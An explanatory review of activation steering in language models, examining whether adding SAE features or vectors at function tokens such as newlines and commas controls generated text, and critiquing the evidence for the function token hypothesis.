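# Controlling text generation by steering function tokens or attention features

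## What does it mean to steer a model through function tokens or attention?

Activation steering controls what a language model writes by changing numbers inside the model while it runs. The model's weights, the parameters set by training, stay the same. People more often control a model by prompting it or by fine-tuning it (training it further on chosen examples). *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes drawbacks of both methods. A prompt has no setting for how strongly a behaviour should show, and fine-tuning requires another round of training. Steering lets the user adjust that strength without retraining the model.

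A steering method can change a model's processing at many places. One proposal is to make the change at function tokens, which are very common tokens with little meaning of their own, such as commas, newlines and "the". This proposal draws on *Memory Retrieval and Consolidation in Large Language Models through Function Tokens* (Zhang, Lin and Li, 2025), which argues that these tokens retrieve from the context whatever best predicts the next word. Another proposal is to make the change inside attention, the part of the model that moves information from one word to another.

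### From a prompt to the next token

A tokenizer first splits the prompt "The capital of Russia is" into five tokens. Tokens can be words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. The model, which is almost always a transformer, then replaces each token with a vector, a long list of numbers that it learned in training. In Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model often used in this research, each vector has 4,096 numbers.

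From here on, each of the five positions has one running vector, called the residual stream. Each layer of the model adds to it twice, first through attention and then through a small network that works on each position separately. Attention is therefore the only place in a layer where tokens communicate, as *DISCO* (Torop, Masoomi and colleagues, 2025) points out. If the vector at "is" comes to hold anything about Russia, some attention head has put it there.

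An attention head is a unit that lets one position draw on earlier ones, and each layer has many. The head multiplies the (rescaled) vector at every position by three learned matrices, which gives three shorter vectors per token: a query, a key and a value. To update the position of "is", the head compares the query q at "is" with the key k of each token up to and including "is". The share of attention that goes to token j is

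attention weight on j = exp(q · kⱼ / √d) ÷ Σᵢ exp(q · kᵢ / √d)

where d is the number of entries in a key and the sum runs over the current token and all the earlier ones. This operation is the softmax. It turns any set of scores into positive shares that sum to one, and it exaggerates differences between the scores. Suppose the five scores q · k / √d are 0 for "The", 2 for "capital", 0 for "of", 3 for "Russia" and 0 for "is" (the numbers are invented). Then "Russia" gets about 66% of the attention, "capital" 24%, and each of the other tokens 3%.

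The head's output at "is" is the average of the five values, weighted by those shares, so here it comes mostly from the value at "Russia". Queries and keys determine how much of each token's value gets passed on. Another learned matrix brings the output back to full length, and the layer adds up the results from all its heads.

After the last layer, the model uses only the vector at the final position. It multiplies this vector by a matrix with one row for each token in its vocabulary to score every possible next token, and a second softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If the prediction is correct, "Moscow" has the highest probability. The model appends it, and the new token becomes the final position for the next prediction. Changing the vector at "is" therefore affects the prediction of "Moscow" directly, while changing the vector at "Russia" can affect it only through the attention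 of later positions.

### Adding a vector

The basic operation of steering is an addition:

h ← h + αv

Here h is an activation, such as the residual stream at one layer and position. The steering vector v is a direction associated with a trait, and α is the steering strength. A negative α suppresses the trait. The remaining layers then process the altered activation as usual. The method relies on an empirical finding, reviewed in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), that truthfulness, refusal, sentiment and many other traits correspond to linear directions in a model's activations.

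According to Torop and colleagues, the most common way to find v is to take a difference of means. Researchers run texts that have the trait and texts that lack it through the model and save one activation per text. They usually save the last token's activation because it is the only one that can reflect the whole text. Then they average the activations in each set and subtract one average from the other.

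Suppose a model's activations have two dimensions. Two texts about Russia produce the activations (3, 1) and (5, 1), and two texts about other things produce (1, 2) and (1, 0). The means are (4, 1) and (1, 1), so their difference v is (3, 0). Adding v with α = 1 moves (1, 2) to (4, 2) and (1, 0) to (4, 0), which gives the texts about other things the same mean as the texts about Russia. The second coordinate doesn't change because both sets have the same average there. In practice, the two sets nearly always differ in something besides the trait, perhaps length or tone, and v includes that difference too.

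With α = 2, the same activation lands at (7, 2), further out than either text about Russia. Such overshooting is the usual explanation for why heavy steering spoils the text. *Right Token, Right Time* (Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues, 2026) describes it as displacing activations from the distribution the model was trained on, and the displacement accumulates when every new token is steered. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) treats the choice of strength as a trade-off between the desired effect and distortion of the next-token prediction.

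Values of α are not comparable across papers because researchers scale v differently. Some first scale it to length one, as in *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026), while others, including Torop and colleagues, use the unscaled difference. In the toy example, α = 2 means a push of length 2 under the first convention and 6 under the second.

Another source of steering vectors is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE. This is a small separate network that rewrites an activation y as a sum of directions from a large dictionary,

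y ≈ c₁f₁ + c₂f₂ + … + cₙfₙ

with nearly all of the coefficients c at zero. Each direction f is a feature. An encoder computes the coefficients and sets the weak ones to zero, and a decoder adds up what is left. In the version that Zhang and colleagues train, the SAE pays a penalty for the squared error of its reconstruction and a further penalty for every coefficient that is not zero.

The second penalty favours reconstructions that use fewer features. For example, a dictionary in two dimensions might hold three directions, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The activation (3, 4) is 3 times the first plus 4 times the second, but it is also 5 times the third. Both reconstructions are exact, so training favours the one that uses a single feature. A dictionary can hold more directions than the activation has entries, and real ones hold far more. Zhang and colleagues train SAEs with 65,536 features,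 sixteen for every entry of the activation, and for the open model Gemma 2 9B they use a ready-made SAE with about a million.

Many features have a recognizable meaning. In Gemma, Zhang and colleagues identify one feature for "Russia" and another for speaking Chinese. Steering with a feature means using its direction as v. Eshraghi and colleagues combine several features. They find those that are more active in texts with the trait than in neutral texts, add up the directions of the top few, and scale the sum to length one. They expect the result to be less mixed up with other traits than a difference of means. That is plausible, but their experiments do not test it, since they use the same direction for every method they compare.

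### Two definitions of a function token

Linguists distinguish content words, such as nouns and most verbs, from function words, such as articles, prepositions, conjunctions and pronouns. Function words have little meaning of their own and show how the other words relate. English has only around 150 of them, yet they make up about half of any text.

Zhang and colleagues defined function tokens by frequency so that a program could identify them without any grammar. They ran the Llama 3.1 tokenizer over SlimPajama, a large collection of web text, and ranked the tokens in a billion-token sample from most to least frequent. Starting from the top, they counted tokens as function tokens until the list covered 40% of all occurrences. This gave 122 function tokens, and every other token is a content token.

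The most frequent tokens on the list are grammatical words and punctuation. The comma accounts for 3.6% of all tokens, "the" for 3.2% and the full stop for 2.3%. Further down, the list also includes all ten digits, "people", "time", "said", "new" and "201", which begins many recent dates. The rule classes "he" as a function token but "she" as a content token. The backslash qualifies although it occurs in only 1.3% of documents, presumably because it is so common in code and mathematical notation. Zhang and colleagues fairly call the list an approximation of the linguistic class, but a finding about these 122 tokens could reflect only their frequency, not their grammatical role.

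In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) define function tokens differently, using a short handmade list of three articles, ten prepositions and six punctuation marks. The list omits the newline, which is the token at which Zhang and colleagues steer. In one experiment, Dangal and Shakya replace function tokens with newlines as neutral filler, a choice they count among their limitations.

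Function vectors are easy to confuse with function tokens. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, found that when a prompt demonstrates a task through examples, a small number of attention heads carry a compact representation of that task, which they called a function vector. "Function" here has its mathematical sense of a rule that takes an input to an output, and does not refer to function words. The confusion is easy partly because researchers often extract these vectors at punctuation. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) extracts them from the last colon of a prompt with eight examples, and finds that almost all the vectors that work come from colons.

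### Which position, and which part

Every method requires two choices that are easy to confuse: which positions in the text to intervene at, and which part of the model to intervene on. "Steer at function tokens" specifies only the first and "steer the queries" only the second, so the two proposals can be combined, for example by steering the queries only at commas.

Eshraghi and colleagues write the choice of position into the formula:

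h ← h + mαv

The gate m is 1 at steered tokens and 0 at all others. A fixed steering budget sets the share of generated tokens at which m may be 1, so that two methods can steer different tokens but the same number of them.

Steering can target any part of the attention formula. One can add a vector to the queries or values, as Torop and colleagues do, or add a number to the scores before the softmax, as Dangal and Shakya do for function tokens. In the Russia example, adding 1 to the score of "capital", without any steering vector, raises its share of attention from 24% to about 47% and lowers that of "Russia" to the same level.

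| Work | Position | Part of the model | What the method adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | last token of the prompt | residual stream, one layer | SAE features |
| *From Behavior to Mechanism* | every token | residual stream, one layer | mean-difference vector |
| Eshraghi and colleagues | a fixed share of generated tokens | residual stream, one layer | sum of SAE features |
| Torop and colleagues | every token | queries, values or both, in chosen heads | mean-difference vectors |
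| Dangal and Shakya | function tokens, as targets of attention | attention scores, all layers and heads | a constant |

The position at which a steering vector is added can matter a good deal. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) studies whether models report states that researchers inject into them. When the researchers added a vector only at the tokens of the task, 58.9% of Llama 3.1 8B's answers were identical to those of a control run. When they also added it at each token of the answer, the figure fell to 17.2%. The second intervention also covered more tokens, so the drop could be due to their position, their number, or both.

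A steering vector's effect can also depend on the position where researchers measure it. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) compares two vectors for multiple-choice questions, one measured at the end of the scenario and one measured just before the answer. Both were applied just before the answer, but the vector from the end of the scenario moved the model's choices about 92% less, and rescaling it to the length of the other did not restore the effect. So a vector that works well at newlines may do so partly because it was also measured there.

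### How to tell whether steering worked

The obvious check is whether the trait appears in the text, and researchers mostly use another language model to judge this. In *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark for steering methods, the judge gives 0 if the concept is absent, 1 if it appears minimally or awkwardly, and 2 if the text incorporates it well. The judge is instructed to ignore grammar and logical coherence, so incoherent text can still earn points.

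For that reason the score needs company. Yang and colleagues, following *AxBench*, have a judge rate each response from 0 to 2 on three counts: whether the concept appears, whether the response still addresses the instruction, and whether it is fluent. They combine the ratings C, I and F with a harmonic mean,

overall = 3 ÷ (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

and set the result to zero if any rating is zero. A response with ratings of 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5. One that is full of the concept and perfectly fluent but ignores the question gets 2, 0 and 2, and scores nothing, where an ordinary average would have given it 1.33. Yang and colleagues also run the steered model on standard tests of knowledge, mathematics, bias and safety, because damage can turn up far from the trait in question.

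Eshraghi and colleagues measure steering differently. They use a classifier to score the text for toxicity or emotion, and take the change in score from the unsteered model as the effect. To assess quality, they have two judge models compare the steered and unsteered responses. They also use simpler statistics for repetition, variety and perplexity, which is high when a language model assigns a text low probability. Steering Gemma 2 2B away from toxicity at every token raised perplexity from 23.0 to 41.2, and the judges picked the steered response as better in only 43% to 45% of cases.

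Both approaches evaluate finished text. One can also measure how far steering moved the next-token probabilities, usually with the Jensen-Shannon divergence. This measures how far the probability distributions with and without steering each lie from their average, and takes the mean of the two distances. It is 0 for identical distributions and about 0.69 (with natural logarithms) for distributions that share no outcome. If steering changes the probabilities of two answers from 50% each to 90% and 10%, the divergence is about 0.10, close to the 0.11 that *What Does Activation Steering Control?* reports for its more effective vector.

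The measure is good at detecting small effects that never change the chosen word, but it can't distinguish a meaningful vector from a random one that shifts the probabilities by the same amount. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* therefore compares the vector under study with random vectors scaled to shift the predictions equally, to within 3%. Because the disturbances are about the same size, any remaining difference in the model's behaviour comes from the vector's direction.

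## Why might function tokens be good handles?

Function tokens such as commas and newlines may be good places to add a steering vector because the model has to predict the next token from these positions, even though the tokens have almost no meaning of their own. In the Russia example, the vector at "is" must contain enough information to predict "Moscow", and the word "is" supplies none of it. If such positions collect the information the next word depends on, a feature added at one of them becomes part of what the model uses to predict it.

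In October 2025, Zhang and colleagues at ByteDance generalized this idea into what they call the function token hypothesis, which has two parts. The first is that when a model runs, function tokens activate the features from the context that best predict the next token, and so direct the prediction. The second, which would explain how function tokens came to work this way, is that having to predict content tokens from function tokens during training makes the model learn new features. Steering depends only on the first part.

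Function tokens may be good handles because they divide a text into nested chunks (phrases, sentences and paragraphs). Inside a chunk, the last word or two often determine the next one. After "the Eiffel", the next word is almost certainly "Tower", whatever the document is about. But after "she moved to", a new chunk begins, and the model needs the earlier text to narrow down the place.

### The token-feature graph

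The main evidence for the first part comes from counting which tokens activate which features. Zhang and colleagues ran 10,000 SlimPajama documents, about five million tokens, through Gemma 2 9B and decomposed the residual stream at layers 9, 20 and 31 with ready-made SAEs of 2²⁰ features each. They then built a graph that links a token to a feature with a single edge if the feature was active at that token at least once anywhere in the documents.

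A few tokens have edges to most of the features. The table shows the running total of features covered as the most frequent tokens are added one at a time.

| Tokens included | Layer 9 | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|
| full stop | 23% | 51% | 37% |
| + comma | 32% | 62% | 50% |
| + "the" | 37% | 67% | 55% |
| + newline | 40% | 71% | 60% |
| all ten most frequent | 49% | 76% | 68% |

From this, Zhang and colleagues conclude that function tokens have access to the whole feature space.

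### How much of this is frequency?

Common tokens have far more chances to gain an edge in the graph. The full stop makes up 2.3% of the text, so it occurs roughly 115,000 times in five million tokens, while a content token might occur 50 times. If 100 features are active at each token (an invented number, since the real one depends on the SAE), those 50 occurrences can produce at most 5,000 edges, or 0.5% of the dictionary. A token would need at least 5,400 occurrences to reach the full stop's 51%, whatever its role in the sentence.

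A token with no special role would also do very well if it were common enough. With 100 out of a million features active at a time, the average feature fires at about one token in 10,000. If it fired at random, the chance of at least one edge to a token that occurs n times would be

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ

This is 0.5% for n = 50 and 99.999% for n = 115,000. The measured 51% is well below 99.999%, presumably because many real features are much rarer than average or respond only to particular words. But the calculation shows that explaining a large gap between common and rare tokens doesn't require a hypothesis about memory.

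The definition of function tokens makes this worse. It makes every function token more common than every content token, so the graph is also comparing frequent tokens with rare ones. They also find that the number of edges per token falls off as a power law, and leave the reason as an open question. Token frequencies follow a power law too (Zipf's law), which could account for much of this pattern.

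Frequency doesn't explain everything in the table, though. The tokens and their counts are the same at every layer, yet the full stop's coverage more than doubles between layers 9 and 20 and then falls. More context may have reached the full stop by the middle of the model, or the SAE at layer 20 may activate more features per token. The newline also adds 4.4 points at layer 20, while "and", the next token by frequency, adds only 0.7. So the newline seems to occur with features that don't occur with the three tokens before it in the table.

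A frequency-matched control would distinguish between these explanations. The simplest version would draw the same number of occurrences of each token, for example 500, and count the different features active at them. If function tokens still reach more features, their frequency is not the reason. Another version needs no sampling. It compares function words with the ordinary nouns and verbs that are on the list because they are frequent enough. "People" and "than" each make up 0.08% of SlimPajama, or about 4,000 occurrences in five million tokens. If grammatical role matters, "than" should have edges to more features than "people" does. Zhang and colleagues report neither comparison.

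A more demanding control would change the language itself. *Function Words as Statistical Cues for Language Learning* (2026) describes altered versions of English that would suit this purpose, although it is about learning, not steering. All but one keep the total number of function words constant. One version merges the 116 English function words into five, which makes each much more common. Another keeps their places but shuffles which word goes where, and a third moves them away from the edges of phrases. Training models on these texts and redrawing the graph for each would show whether features gather at function tokens because of their frequency, grammar or position.

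Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, did correct for frequency, in a related measurement on the small open models Pythia 160M and Gemma 2 2B. Their SAE gives each feature a state that carries over from token to token:

state = λ × previous state + (1 − λ) × current activation

Training sets λ separately for each feature. With λ = 0 the state reflects only the current token, while with λ = 0.9 about half of the state remains after seven tokens. They sorted the features into five groups by λ and checked which kinds of token each group becomes active on. For each kind, they divided its share of the group's activations by its share of the text. If 15% of the activations fall on punctuation, which makes up 10% of the text, the ratio is 1.5.

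By this measure, the slow features (those with a high λ) tend to activate on punctuation and conjunctions, while the fast ones tend to activate on nouns. The slow features also track the topic. A simple classifier using only the slowest features identified the subject of a passage almost as well as one using features that Luo and colleagues had picked using subject labels.

This is better support for the hypothesis than the graph, but it covers only some function tokens. Articles and prepositions fall mostly into a separate category, for which Luo and colleagues claim no such preference. The ratio also counts activations, so it doesn't measure how many different features a comma activates. And the classifier used the accumulated states, which the SAE computes and the language model does not have.

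*Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) gives some reason to doubt another explanation, that common tokens have many edges simply because many features stand for them. At the first layer of GPT-2 small, about two thirds of the features that respond to a single token stand for words ranked between 1,000 and 10,000 in frequency. The thousand most frequent tokens account for only 5.7% of these single-token features, compared with 20.4% of the features that respond to several unrelated things. Most of the features active at a comma are therefore probably not about commas, although one layer of a small, old model is weak evidence for that.

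### Features that reappear

For the hypothesis to hold, function tokens must activate the right features for the text at hand, as well as covering many features. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a version of Gemma 2 9B trained to follow instructions. The prompt is "Answer the question in Chinese: What is the capital of Russia?", followed by "Directly answer the question" and the newline that ends the chat template. The "Speak Chinese" feature first activates at "Chinese", and the "Russia" feature at "Russia". Both reappear at later function tokens such as "the" and the newline, and the "Speak Chinese" feature also reappears at the colon, which comes before "Russia". When the question is about the UK, a "UK" feature replaces the "Russia" feature.

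Frequency can't explain this, because the same newline has different features in the two prompts. But the newline is weaker evidence than it looks, because Zhang and colleagues selected the features by their activity there. They ranked the features by their strength at the final newline and kept the smallest set that could produce the trait. The model also predicts the first word of its answer from that position, so any token there would have to carry the country and the language. Adding the features there changes the answers, which confirms that the position matters but not that the kind of token does.

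The colon and the earlier "the" have neither problem, but they come from two nearly identical prompts. Zhang and colleagues also say that content tokens show little sign of reactivating features. Counting how often they do across a few thousand varied prompts could establish whether that holds in general.

Birardi and Paulo (2026) describe similar behaviour in Gemma 2 2B in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*. On the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", one feature looks like a detector for the word "is". Across several more prompts, it peaks at "is", "the" and "as", and is highest at a "the" right before "capital". They therefore label it "Say (capital)", a feature that promotes the word "capital".

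They also tested their labels by intervening. Suppressing the features for one US state and amplifying those for another redirected the model to the second state's capital in 73% of 2,450 pairs. Random sets with the same number of features in the same layers did so in 0.7%. This is a good control, and the token-feature graph lacks one like it. But the swaps could also include features for the names of cities and states, so they don't isolate the effect of features that peak at function words.

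These features may also peak at function words simply because of English word order. To promote a word directly, a feature must be active just before it, and the token before an English noun is very often "the" or "a". Birardi and Paulo's rule for this type of feature requires a peak at a function word, so finding them there is partly a matter of definition.

### Does the hardest prediction dominate training?

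For the second part of the hypothesis, Zhang and colleagues trained two models from scratch on 627 billion tokens. Both follow the design of Llama 3.1 8B, but the smaller one has only two layers and 1.5 billion parameters. They divided all next-token predictions into four groups by whether the current and next tokens are function or content tokens. The loss is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave the actual next token. The last column shows the 8B losses converted back into probabilities.

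| Current → next token | Loss, 1.5B | Loss, 8B | Typical p, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| function → content | 4.88 | 4.27 | 1.4% |
| content → content | 3.69 | 3.08 | 4.6% |
| function → function | 2.12 | 1.87 | 15% |
| content → function | 1.90 | 1.64 | 19% |

Predicting a content token from a function token is clearly the hardest task. Zhang and colleagues infer that this task dominates training and drives the growth of features, but that doesn't follow from its high mean loss.

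A group's contribution to the total loss also depends on its size, which they do not report. If function tokens, at 40% of the text, were placed at random, function → content would cover 24% of all predictions and content → content 36%. Multiplying by the 8B losses gives 0.24 × 4.27 = 1.02 for the first and 0.36 × 3.08 = 1.11 for the second, so function → content, the supposedly dominant group, would contribute less. Function tokens aren't placed at random in real text, and function → content would contribute more if it made up over about 25% of all predictions. Its share may well be that high, but the losses alone can't confirm it.

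Loss also doesn't measure how strongly a prediction changes the model. Training adjusts the weights according to the gradient, and the gradient of −ln p with respect to the correct token's score is p − 1. This is −0.986 for p = 1.4% and −0.954 for p = 4.6%, so the gradient is only about 3% larger in magnitude in the first case, although the loss is 39% higher.

Some loss can't be trained away. A model that predicts fair coin flips will have a loss of 0.69 however long it trains, because its updates after heads and after tails cancel out. Many nouns can follow "she bought a", so part of the 4.27 loss must come from this kind of uncertainty.

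The comparison between the two models is also evidence against function tokens. Moving from 1.5B to 8B lowered the loss by 0.61 for both function → content and content → content, but by only about 0.25 for the two groups in which the next token is a function token. The improvement seems to depend on the kind of token being predicted, and hardly at all on the kind that precedes it.

Part of the gap between the two content groups probably comes from tokenization, because many content → content predictions only complete a word or name that has already begun. Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, read a provisional next-token prediction from every layer of four open models. For answers of several tokens, such as "New York City", the first token appeared at a much later layer than the rest.

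Gupta and colleagues also found that function words and punctuation emerge in earlier layers than nouns and verbs. This agrees with Zhang and colleagues, whose models learned to predict "the", "of" and the comma within the first 3,000 training steps. Gupta and colleagues explain their result by frequency, since a common token is the best prediction for a layer with little context. In Pythia 6.9B, the ten most common tokens make up more than 75% of the first layer's top predictions but only about a third of the final predictions. These findings are about predicting function tokens, whereas steering needs function tokens to be good positions to predict from.

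Zhang and colleagues counted features in the smaller model after 3,000, 50,000 and 130,000 training steps. The number grew, and so did the lead of function tokens in the graph. Token frequencies in the data don't change during training, so something else must have widened that lead. But to keep reconstruction quality comparable, they lowered the SAE's penalty on active features from 10 to 4 and then to 2.5, and a weaker penalty allows more features to be active. A direct test would leave the function → content predictions out of the training loss and see whether fewer features develop, but they don't report one.

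### Context stored at common tokens

In *The Changing Geometry of Grammar*, Vallisa, Ravenda and colleagues (2026) tested whether function words carry the topic of a text, using 928 medical abstracts labelled with one of 15 specialties, such as oncology or cardiology. At every layer, they averaged the vectors of each abstract's determiners, pronouns and prepositions, and trained a simple classifier to predict the specialty from the average. They did the same with nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs.

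Content words did far better than function words in the early layers, but function words improved steeply around layer 19 and almost matched them. The word "the" has nothing to do with oncology, so the information must have come from the surrounding text. Because Vallisa and colleagues define their classes by grammar, the result avoids the problems of a frequency cut-off.

The result is harder to apply to steering. Both models in the experiment are encoders, which read a text in both directions, whereas people nearly always steer decoders, in which each token can draw only on what came before. Vallisa and colleagues left decoders out because a preposition in a decoder can't take in any information from the noun that follows it. The function words also never overtook the content words, so the result gives no reason to prefer them as handles for topic.

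SAE features at sentence boundaries are even weaker evidence. Marcílio-Jr and Eler (2026), in *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models*, explored 36,864 features of SmolLM2, a small open model, and found a cluster of punctuation features. One fires at the full stops and ellipses that end sentences, another at a wider range of boundary marks, and a few at dashes and list markers. A language model wrote these descriptions from the 16 contexts in which each feature was most active, and nobody intervened on the features. The features suggest that SmolLM2 represents where sentences end. But a feature that fires at every full stop doesn't distinguish a sentence about Russia from one about cooking, and the hypothesis requires full stops to carry that difference.

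The most convincing evidence predates the hypothesis. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) identified a direction that separates positive from negative sentiment, then looked for the positions where it affects the output. In one experiment, they gave Pythia 2.8B short stories in which John loves parties, Mark hates them, and both are invited to a gala. The story ends "John feels very", and the model should assign a higher probability to "excited" than to "nervous".

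Tigges and colleagues replaced the attention values at chosen tokens with values from a version of the text in which the feelings were reversed. They held the attention weights fixed because the altered commas might otherwise have received less attention. Replacing the whole phrases about parties, including the commas, reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 75%. Replacing only the two commas reduced it by 37%, about as much as replacing only the words before them, which reduced it by 38%.

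Their importance also grew with distance. In a variant where each statement ended in a full stop, Tigges and colleagues inserted irrelevant sentences after the statement. The full stops had 0.29 times the effect of the phrases with nothing inserted, 0.63 times after 10 irrelevant tokens, 0.92 times after 18 and 1.15 times after 22.

They then tested the model on real film reviews that contained a comma and that it had classified correctly, so accuracy started at 100%. Removing the sentiment direction from every token at every layer lowered accuracy to 62%, where guessing would score 50%. Removing it only at commas lowered accuracy to 82%, so the commas account for 18 of the 38 points lost, or nearly half. Removing random directions everywhere changed the results by less than 1%. The gap between the model's scores for "positive" and "negative" shrank by 71% when the sentiment direction was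 removed everywhere and by 18% when it was removed only at commas, so by this measure the commas' share is about a quarter.

Tigges and colleagues also replaced each comma's entire activation with the average activation of all commas. Accuracy fell by 19 points, hardly more than when they removed the sentiment direction alone. Nearly all the information at the commas that helped with this task therefore seems to lie along a single direction, which is encouraging for steering there by adding a vector.

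The frequency objection doesn't apply to these results, since they come from altering particular commas and measuring the effect. But Tigges and colleagues did not ablate an equal number of ordinary words in the same reviews for comparison, and their analysis shows that sentiment also collects elsewhere. In GPT-2 small, it collects at the second "movie" in "I thought this movie was incredible, I enjoyed it. Conclusion: This movie is". In the party stories, attention heads also write it to the repeated name "John" and to "feels".

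All of these tokens come after the words that express the feeling, as they must, because each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. A comma has the advantage of coming immediately after the phrase and having little meaning of its own to represent. But "movie", "John" and "feels" are content tokens by Zhang and colleagues' rule, so a well-chosen noun or verb might be just as good a handle.

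## What happens when a feature is added at the last function token of a prompt?

Zhang and colleagues steer Gemma 2 9B by changing one vector, at one layer, on the newline token that ends the prompt. People who steer with SAE features usually change the vectors at every token. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025), for instance, describes adding several language features at every token, at several layers. Editing one token is a much smaller intervention, yet it can change both the language and the topic of an answer.

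The newline is the last token of the chat template, the fixed words and markers that separate the user's turn from the model's, so the model begins every answer right after it.

### Finding the feature

To find a feature, Zhang and colleagues start with one prompt that forces the trait and 20 that do not. For "Speak Chinese", the forcing prompt is "Answer the question in Chinese: What is the capital of UK?" The other 20, such as "Where is Mount Fuji?", don't mention a language, so the model answers them in English. Zhang and colleagues use these 20 only to test whether steering works. They call the prompts contrastive, but they don't subtract one set from the other, as they would to compute a mean-difference vector.

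The next step is to choose a layer. They run the forcing prompt and save v, the activation at the final newline. Then they run each test prompt and add v to the activation h at its own final newline:

h ← h + v

They let the model answer and count how often the trait appears. After trying this at each layer, they keep the layer with the highest success rate. This was layer 26 of the model's 42 for "Speak Chinese", "Russia" and "UK".

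Here v is a complete activation, so besides the trait it contains information about the UK, the request for a capital, and whatever the newline has in common across all prompts. The sum contains that common part twice. If the steered model answered the Mount Fuji question with "London" in Chinese, that would count as a success for "Speak Chinese". Layer 26 is therefore the best layer for copying a whole activation from one prompt to another, but a different layer might be better for adding a single feature.

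Zhang and colleagues then use the SAE to isolate the trait. They decompose v into features, rank them from most to least active, and use binary search to find the smallest number k such that adding the top k features produces the trait. Suppose, for illustration, that 64 features are active at the newline. They would first add the top 32. If the answers are in Chinese, they would try the top 16, and if those give English, the top 24. Six tries are enough to find, say, that the top 19 features produce Chinese and the top 18 do not, which makes the nineteenth feature the natural candidate for "Speak Chinese".

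Binary search is quick, but it assumes that adding more features never removes a trait that has already appeared. The search also adds every feature at the same strength, however active it was in the forcing prompt, so the nineteenth feature gets as strong a push as the first. It might produce Chinese only in combination with the 18 before it. The last step addresses this by adding the chosen feature i on its own:

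h ← h + αᵢ W_dec eᵢ

The SAE's decoder matrix W_dec has one column per feature, and eᵢ is a vector with a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere. Their product is column i, the direction of feature i, which serves as the steering vector.

The three features are 15261 ("Speak Chinese"), 9591 ("Russia") and 13751 ("UK"). All three numbers are below 16,384, the size of the smaller ready-made SAEs for Gemma, so Zhang and colleagues probably used one of those rather than the million-feature SAE they used for their token-feature graph. Anyone repeating the experiment would need to know which SAE it was.

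### What the model answers

Without steering, the model answers "Where is Mount Fuji?" with "Japan". When Zhang and colleagues add the "Speak Chinese" feature at the newline, it answers 日本 ("Japan" in Chinese). With the "Russia" feature, it answers "Russia", in English. With both "Speak Chinese" and "UK", it answers 英国 ("UK" in Chinese). Two features added at the same token can therefore change both the language and the topic.

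They repeated this with requests for a university and a tourist attraction, and in the appendix with requests for a name, a drink or a dish. The table gives the answers with "Speak Chinese" alone and combined with each country. All the answers were in Chinese, and Zhang and colleagues translated them into English.

| Answer | "Speak Chinese" | + "UK" | + "Russia" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place of Mount Fuji | Japan | UK | Russia |
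| University | Harvard University | Oxford University | Moscow State University |
| Attraction | Forbidden City | London Eye | Catherine Palace |
| Name | Xiaoyu | Alia | Anna |
| Drink | beer | whiskey | vodka |
| Dish | carbonara | British fish and chips | Russian meatballs |

The answers mostly fit the question. When the "Russia" feature is added, a request for a university still gets a university, and a request for an attraction gets the Catherine Palace or, in another case, the Alexandrinsky Theatre, rather than just the word "Russia". The edit must therefore preserve the request, and the later layers must combine it with the added country. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the features represent general concepts rather than particular words, which seems right for these cases.

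Some cases are weaker than others. Anna is a common name in many countries, and Alia is not especially British. The Forbidden City is also odd, because Zhang and colleagues added only a language feature, not a country feature. Perhaps the "Speak Chinese" feature also makes China a more likely topic, although the model named Harvard for the university with that feature added, or perhaps the model recommends the Forbidden City to anyone who asks in Chinese. Asking the unsteered model the same question in Chinese would help to decide between these explanations.

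The steered model wrongly places Mount Fuji in Russia, although it answers the same question correctly without steering. The edit therefore overrides the model's factual recall as well as how it answers. This is evidence of control, but it also shows that steering a model towards a topic risks confident errors.

The edit changes the prediction of the first token directly. It can also influence later tokens, which can draw on the altered newline through attention in the layers above 26, but those tokens also depend on the ones already written. Once an answer begins with a Chinese character, the model might well continue in Chinese without further steering. One could check this by giving the unsteered model only the first character of 日本 and letting it continue. Nearly all the answers are a single word or name, so the demonstration also doesn't show whether the effect would last for a paragraph.

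We also don't know how often the method works, because Zhang and colleagues don't report the success rates they measured on the 20 test prompts to choose the layer. Those rates would be too high anyway, since they chose the layer and the features on the same prompts. Suppose that adding v worked half the time at every layer. A given layer would have only a 2% chance of succeeding on at least 15 of the 20 prompts, but if the layers were independent, there would be a 58% chance that at least one of the 42 did so. Picking the best layer would then make a 50% success rate look like 75% or more. The main example, "Where is Mount Fuji?", is also one of the 20 prompts used for tuning.

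Selection can't explain the effect. A model hardly ever answers an English question in Chinese by accident, and the features act as controls for one another, because adding "UK" and adding "Russia" at the same token give different answers. The method's reliability on new questions, longer answers and other models is still unknown.

### Function token or last token?

The more serious problem is that the newline is both a function token and the last token of the prompt, which also weakened the evidence from reactivated features. A strong enough edit at the last position should change the answer whatever the token is, so the demonstration would look the same even if function tokens had no special role.

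A control would have to vary the kind of token and its position separately. One way is to write the beginning of the answer for the model and end it in a chosen token. "The country is" ends in a function token and "The country is called" ends in a content token (by the frequency rule), but the next word after either should be the name of a country. For the Mount Fuji question, the experiment would then have four conditions.

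| Steered token | Last position | Earlier position |
|---|---|---|
| Function token | "is" in "The country is" | "is" in the question |
| Content token | "called" in "The country is called" | "Fuji" in the question |

Zhang and colleagues report results only for the top left cell, which contains their newline. If the kind of token matters, adding the "Russia" feature should work more often in the top row than in the bottom one. If only the position matters, it should work about equally often in both rows, with most successes in the left column. Dangal and Shakya use matched content tokens as a control when they insert commas into text, and newline steering needs a similar control.

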